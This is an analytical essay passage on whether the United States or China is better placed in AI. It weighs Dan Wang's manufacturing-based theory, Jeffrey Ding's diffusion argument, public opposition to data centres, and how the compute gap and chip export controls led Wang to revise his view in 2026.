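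Wang doesn't know whether the robot route will work, but he thinks it "might have a shot". Its obvious weakness is speed, because a factory robot has to pick up a real part and wait for it to drop, while a software agent can run thousands of experiments in a simulation. If AI can improve itself mainly by writing code and testing it on chips, robots will be a slow way to get to AGI. But if software-only progress stalls because the models lack data about the physical world, China's factories would be a very good place to collect it, and China gets the robots in any case.

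### Jeffrey Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, agrees with Wang that the spread of AI matters more than who invents it, but disagrees about which country this favours.

Ding's theory concerns general-purpose technologies, which make work more productive in almost every industry. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. In The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast interview, he offers a test: advances in AI will transform electric vehicles, but not the other way around. Electric vehicles are important, but they have only one main use.

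He argues that no country can keep a technology this broad to itself, so the largest gains go to countries that are close to the frontier and very good at spreading the technology. He thinks spreading it depends most on ordinary engineers. During the first Industrial Revolution, France produced many of the breakthroughs, but more people in Britain understood applied mechanics. In the second, Americans went to Germany for doctorates in chemistry, yet the United States came out ahead because it trained a wider base of mechanical engineers.

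Spreading a technology also takes time, because organisations have to change around it. Factory owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. They gained little until they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Ding expects AI to take several decades for similar reasons. Asked about recursive self-improvement, he said he still expected commercial use to be messier, with people needed to deploy and monitor the systems.

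Ding thinks the United States is better placed because its universities are varied and decide for themselves what to teach. Japan, by contrast, tried to run its software engineering curriculum centrally, and China has tried to establish an AI major across its university system. Ding also uses Japan to warn against judging a country by its most impressive industries. Japan's productivity rose from about 30 percent of the American level to within 5 percent of it at one point, and the country led the world in consumer electronics and cars. But its service industries lagged, and it fell behind in applying computers across the economy.

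Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a Senate committee that China's weak capacity to spread technology showed it was "far from being a science and technology superpower". He calls this weakness a diffusion deficit. The idea, as ChinaTalk explains it, is that a rising power that innovates well but spreads technology badly is less likely to sustain its rise than its inventions suggest.

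This is a problem for Wang's contrast. On Ding's theory, AI in American law firms and hospitals counts as much as AI in Chinese factories, and probably affects more workers. A Chinese lead in robots could turn out like the Japanese lead in televisions. Wang might reply that drones and munitions matter in a war in a way that slide decks don't, which is true but concerns military power more than prosperity.

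Ding's case for America is less secure than his general theory. If ordinary engineers matter most, China has many of them, so his argument depends on how well Chinese institutions train and use them. He also made this case before the State Council issued its AI Plus document in August 2025. His precedents are all technologies that couldn't help anyone reorganise a factory or an office. AI might be able to, in which case it could spread faster than electricity did, and training engineers would matter less.

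Wang and Ding discussed AI at Harvard on 22 October 2025. The programme of Harvard Kennedy School's *Industrial Policy and Economic Security Conference* (2025) lists them in the same session, with the economist Jason Furman as discussant. Wang spoke on "Will China Win in AI?" and Ding on "Running the Right AI Race". Ding's talk took its name from RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), which he had published three weeks earlier. The paper argues that Washington is preparing for a sprint to AGI when it faces an "AI diffusion marathon", and calls for a national strategy to spread AI. So although Ding is optimistic about American institutions, he shares Wang's complaint that nobody has a plan.

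### Will the public accept it?

Wide use of AI depends on public acceptance, and Wang thinks American laboratories have made this harder to win. In his letter, he mentions Amodei's warning that AI could push unemployment to 20 percent, and wonders whether this endears Amodei's product to the public. He again blames the laboratories for frightening people in his Freedom Frequency essay, and cites a survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI in which 84 percent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share.

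The gap is very large, but the survey can't show that the laboratories caused it. Chinese people have also seen new technology and rising incomes arrive together for decades, and some may hesitate to criticise something their government promotes.

Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, which draws on *Breakneck*, agrees that China may be years ahead in deployment and public trust. But it recommends more attention to safety, arguing that people will widely accept AI only if they trust it. Wang worries that talk of danger scares people off. Both could be right, since a company can say less about catastrophe while doing more to prevent it. But gaining public acceptance wouldn't justify laboratories keeping quiet about risks they believe in.

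Data centres became an election issue before the November 2026 midterms. *FP Week in Review 46*, a news roundup from the newsletter Faster, Please!, linked to a poll by the news site Heatmap in which 75 percent of Americans opposed data centre development in their area. It also linked to an Axios report that the uproar was disrupting the midterms, and to a Washington Post story about a memo warning that Ohio senator Jon Husted could lose his seat over ties to data centres.

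This opposition only partly supports Wang. His letter mentioned unease about rising electricity bills, but that is an ordinary objection to a large industrial building, and people could raise it without having heard the head of an AI lab talk about extinction.

Local opposition to data centres doesn't stop people from using AI. A hospital in a town that rejects a data centre can use one in another state. But if enough towns refuse, computing capacity will become scarcer and more expensive, which will slow deployment too. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby argues that Washington is trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation going, and that these aims partly conflict. Beijing can put a data centre more or less where it likes, which makes building much easier but also means that nobody knows whether local residents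 would have voted for it.

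## What decides who comes out ahead, and why did Wang revise his view in 2026?

Wang based his expectations for Chinese AI on what he had seen of Chinese cars, batteries and drones. He thinks countries get ahead in technology when they have factories, suppliers and experienced workers close together, good infrastructure and fierce competition. He used to think this would probably let China win at AI in the long run. By November 2026 he had become more hopeful about the United States, mainly because China can't get enough chips.

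### Deep infrastructure

Wang and Kroeber (2025) set out the theory most fully in their Foreign Affairs essay *The Real China Model*, which also appeared as Kritik Bakis' *Beijing's Enduring Formula for Wealth and Power* (2025). They accept part of the usual explanation for China's success, that the government chose industries to support and some companies copied or stole foreign technology. Beijing spent one to two percent of GDP a year on subsidies, cheap credit and tax breaks. But they think this explanation misses most of what happened.

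The state also built expressways, ports and a phone network that reached almost everyone. Every year for 25 years, it has added power plants equal to Britain's entire supply. More than 70 million people work in Chinese industry, and they carry their process knowledge from product to product. Someone in Shenzhen might assemble iPhones one year and Huawei phones the next, then build drones or car batteries. As a result, the country already has most of what it needs to make a new product.

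Wang won't separate innovation from scaling up, because people who make a product every day find ways to improve it, and a country that stops making it loses those improvements. On Manifold, he asked what use it was to go from zero to one without being able to go from one to a hundred.

In his letter, Wang calls fierce competition probably the most underrated part of the Chinese system. By his rule of thumb, an American, German or Japanese carmaker takes five years to get a new design onto the road, while a Chinese one takes about 18 months. Chinese companies compete away each other's profits, which is good for customers but bad for shareholders.

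Wang and Kroeber acknowledged that subsidies keep weak companies alive and that price wars leave the good ones with less money for research. The chip industry has received over $100 billion in direct state support since 2014, and some of its projects were frauds. They still thought slow growth and American sanctions were unlikely to disrupt China's model.

### Tesla and Xiaomi

Wang's neatest evidence comes from Tesla's corporate disclosures. A worker at its Chinese factory produces an average of 47 vehicles a year, compared with 20 at its Californian factory. Tesla runs both factories, so the comparison avoids many of the differences between, say, BYD and Ford. Wang thinks automation explains much of the gap.

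But cars per worker is a crude measure because it doesn't account for how many hours people work or which models they build. It also depends on how much of the car the factory makes itself, since a plant that makes its own seats needs more workers per car than one that buys them. Wang could fairly reply that having suppliers nearby is his point, but then the suppliers' workers should be counted too, which would probably shrink the gap.

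His other favourite comparison is between two phone companies. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, announced in 2021 that the company would put $10 billion into electric cars. In June 2025 a Xiaomi set a speed record for electric vehicles at the Nürburgring, a difficult German racetrack. Apple began considering a car in 2014, when it had $40 billion in cash, and gave up ten years later after spending $10 billion. Wang's letter says Xiaomi took four years to start shipping cars. The Foreign Affairs essay puts its first car about a year before the Nürburgring record, so the time was closer to three years, which strengthens his case.

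Wang and Kroeber attribute the difference to the battery partners, electronics suppliers and experienced workers that Xiaomi had nearby and Apple did not. This is plausible, but Apple may also have decided, sensibly, that selling cars was a worse business than selling phones. Tesla shows that an American start-up can become a large carmaker. The comparison also picks one Chinese success out of a crowded field, in which the number of electric-vehicle companies fell from 57 to 49 between 2022 and 2025. According to a review of *Breakneck* in American Affairs, Wang relies more on vivid narrative than on statistics, and the Xiaomi story is likewise vivid but short on statistical support.

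Wang answers the point about business by comparing Xiaomi with AppLovin, a mobile advertising company. When he wrote his letter, Xiaomi was worth $130 billion, about half as much as AppLovin. He considered this an indictment of financial valuations, because a country gets more power from a company that can decide to make cars and then make them.

### From cars to AI

Wang applied the theory to AI in the 2025 letter. Electricity was China's clearest advantage. American generating capacity has barely grown since 2000, while China's rose from a third of the American level in 2000 to more than two and a half times the American level by 2024. He praised American companies for building data centres, but thought the country hadn't prepared for the other bottlenecks and that Trump's dislike of wind turbines had made matters worse.

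He also doubted that America's advantage in talent would last. Chinese researchers in American laboratories may earn ten times what they would at home, but some will tire of uncertain visas, prefer life in Shanghai or miss their mothers. China regularly installs as many manufacturing robots as the rest of the world combined, and those robots can supply training data.

That left compute, where the United States was clearly ahead. Wang doubted that this lead would last either, because Trump had been generous about selling Beijing chips that were close to the best. He warned that China might do better once compute was no longer the main bottleneck.

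Semiconductors are an awkward exception to the theory. In his letter, Wang names aviation and semiconductors as two fields in which China is still substantially behind. AI depends on semiconductors more than on almost any other manufactured product, so China's record in cars and solar panels may be a poor guide to how it will do in AI.

### Dean Ball and the American bet

Wang's letter recommends an essay by Dean Ball, who helped write the White House's action plan on AI. Ball found it intriguing, he wrote in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that each country had settled on the strategy that suited it best. He described advanced AI as software that companies deliver through high-end chips and cloud computing, with help from clever finance and law, and called this America's "civilizational bread and butter". Embodied AI depends on mass manufacturing and dense trade networks, which favour China.

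Wang took a warning from the same essay, in which Ball wrote that the US economy was "increasingly a highly leveraged bet on deep learning", the technique behind today's AI models. Leverage magnifies losses as well as gains. If deep learning stalled, America would own many expensive data centres, while China would still have its battery and motor factories. Wang thinks it unbecoming for the world's largest economy to depend so much on one technology, and says the strategy would suit a small country better.

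Ball and Wang agree on most of the facts. Ball sees the two strategies as complementary, which he calls a "sad reality", while Wang wants the United States to be stronger along the whole supply chain. A division of labour works well as long as both sides keep trading. Wang has good reason to worry, because in 2025 Trump quickly withdrew tariffs of roughly 150 percent after Xi denied rare earth magnets to most of the world.

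However, the money and engineers that Wang would put into magnets and batteries as insurance can't also go into data centres. If AI becomes as useful as its makers expect, some of that investment will have reduced America's compute lead, which he now values more highly.

### What Wang wrote in November 2026

In Freedom Frequency, Wang asks whether the lawyerly society or the engineering state has the better strategy. He says he used to think China was better placed in the longer run. Its giant constraint was compute, and if it could solve that, by making leading chips itself or persuading Washington to relax export controls, it would have almost every other advantage. These are the main figures he gives:

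| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute capacity, with China as 1 | roughly 7 | 1 |
| Generating capacity added since 2020 | roughly 200 gigawatts | nearly 2,000 gigawatts |
| Nuclear plants under construction | 0 | 39 |
| Companies worth over $1 trillion | a dozen | 0 |
| Main share index since the start of 2026 | up about 10% | down 12% |

Wang says he changed his view because China's weaknesses "have grown daunting too". The first and most important is the compute gap, which is still widening. American labs get the newest chips, while Chinese labs scramble to rent or smuggle what they need. Chinese labs have to get around Beijing's rules as well as Washington's, because Beijing wants them to buy Chinese chips. Wang expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade, and possibly far longer, to come close to the leading American ones.

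Wang also says that the leaders of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi can't forget what Beijing did to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, in the regulatory crackdown that began in 2020. Unemployment in China is high, and consumers are spending little. He acknowledges that America has tariffs, rising energy prices and growing worries about jobs, but says its entrepreneurs have less to fear from their government.

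What he asks of Americans is in the subtitle: to pull ahead, they "must settle their AI fears and energize their hopes".

Wang had already described some of this in his 2025 letter, including frightened entrepreneurs and young people who couldn't find work. He argued then that these problems wouldn't stop Chinese technology, because breakthroughs "can occur even in a suffering society". He also blamed competition for China's sluggish stock market and dismissed market values as a guide to national strength. In November, however, he cited share indexes and the number of trillion-dollar companies as evidence for America.

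The two positions can be reconciled. A carmaker can learn a lot on thin margins, but an AI laboratory has to buy enormous amounts of compute, so it depends more on revenue and investors. Wang makes part of this argument when he says that American laboratories' revenue lets them attract talent, and that Chinese researchers come for the compute as well as the pay. If this is right, the American talent advantage he once doubted will last about as long as the compute advantage.

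Wang revised his view mostly because of chips. His earlier claim that China would be better placed if it had enough compute could still be true, but he is now much less confident that China will get enough soon.

### Do the figures hold up?

In CFR's summer 2026 podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, said his team had calculated that the rest of the world has 10 to 12 times as much compute as the Chinese ecosystem can use. Wang's sevenfold figure compares China with the United States alone. If both are right, America has between 58 and 70 percent of the compute outside China, which is believable.

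It is harder to say whether the gap is widening. Wang could be right about the amount of compute even if China isn't falling further behind in proportion. If America has seven units of compute and China has one, and both double, the difference grows from six units to twelve but the ratio stays at seven to one. Schneider said the ratio was "still" 10 or 12 to 1, which sounds more steady than growing.

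His electricity figures make China's expansion look a little larger than it is, because they measure what plants can produce at full output, and solar panels produce nothing at night. In a Hoover Institution interview earlier in 2026, Wang said China had built around 300 gigawatts of solar power the previous year and the United States about 30. If solar panels average 15 percent of full output and nuclear plants 90 percent, those 300 gigawatts supply about as much electricity over a year as 50 gigawatts of nuclear plants, which is still a huge amount to build in one year.

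More important, China's spare electricity can't make up for its shortage of chips. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use energy less efficiently. Suppose a Chinese chip uses as much power as an American one and does a third of the work. A laboratory then needs three times as many chips and three times the power to do the same job, and China can't supply the extra chips even though it can easily supply the power.

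America has the opposite problem, with plenty of chips and not enough new power. The power shortage looks easier to fix, because a country can build gas plants, solar farms and transmission lines in several years if it wants to, while Wang thinks competitive Chinese chips are at least a decade away. This is a good reason to rate America's chances higher, provided Americans build the power plants.

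The ten-year estimate is the least certain of Wang's figures. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* supports him. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Joe Biden's National Security Council, argues there that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and rejects the claim by Nvidia's chief executive that China is "nanoseconds behind". Nvidia wants to sell to China, and McGuire served in the administration that brought in the export controls, so neither is neutral. Wang and Kroeber recall that SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, learned to make seven-nanometre chips after American sanctions, which many people had thought unlikely. But making a working chip is much easier than making millions that can compete with Nvidia's.

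### The people who put compute first

Wang has moved towards a view that others already held. According to ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, belonged to a small White House team that saw the importance of compute and moved early on export controls. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote *Voltcraft*, a report on how compute shapes the global balance of power. According to a summary in Faster, Please!, he thinks the race is about more than who has the best models or whose models spread furthest.

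Schneider gives the clearest reason for thinking so. He expects the two countries to end up roughly level on data and algorithms, because people can copy methods, steal a model's trained parameters and pay others to label data. He thinks the outcome over ten years depends on how much AI a country can run. Training a model takes far less compute than serving it to a whole economy.

Putting compute first fits Wang's emphasis on diffusion. A Chinese factory needs compute every time its AI inspects a part, and a hospital needs it every time its AI reads a scan. A country with one-seventh of its rival's compute may have to ration it, even if it has excellent plans for using AI. Wang can therefore put compute first without accepting that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

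Sebastian Mallaby, who hosted the podcast, objected that companies outside China can run an open-weight Chinese model such as Kimi K3 on American cloud services, where China's compute shortage doesn't matter. If enough customers do this, American laboratories will lose revenue that would have paid for research. Schneider agreed that this was a significant long-term threat to their business.

### What this concedes about export controls

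In 2025 Wang and Kroeber called the American playbook of export controls, tariffs and scattershot industrial policy "ineffective". They wrote that restrictions on AI technology had done little to prevent the rise of DeepSeek and had made Chinese companies less dependent on American ones. In the Hoover interview, Wang listed export controls among the measures from Trump's first term and said most of those measures had backfired. By November he was writing that China is "severely compute-constrained because of American controls on the exports of chips".

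This is a substantial concession, because the controls have limited what Wang now considers most important. His earlier evidence was mostly about whether companies survived. Huawei's revenue had recovered, SMIC's had doubled and DeepSeek had built an excellent model, but all of that could happen during a severe national shortage of chips.

He can still say that the controls failed to keep Chinese models years behind and that they encouraged China to develop its own chips. Mallaby goes further. According to The Wire China, he argued in the *New York Times* after a visit to China that the controls had failed and that the two countries should negotiate on AI safety. Graylin and colleagues report that compute scarcity in China is now "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Chinese laboratories have reorganised around the shortage, but it still puts them at a disadvantage, partly because their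 engineers have to spend time adapting models to Chinese chips.

The export controls caused only part of the compute gap. Beijing has added to the shortage by discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips, though it might have cared less about buying Chinese ones if Washington had never threatened the supply.

Wang's more favourable view of America's chances thus depends partly on chip export controls, a policy he had called ineffective. He thinks China will need at least a decade to make its own leading chips. But if Washington relaxes the controls, Chinese laboratories could have much more compute within a year or two, and plenty of electricity to run it.
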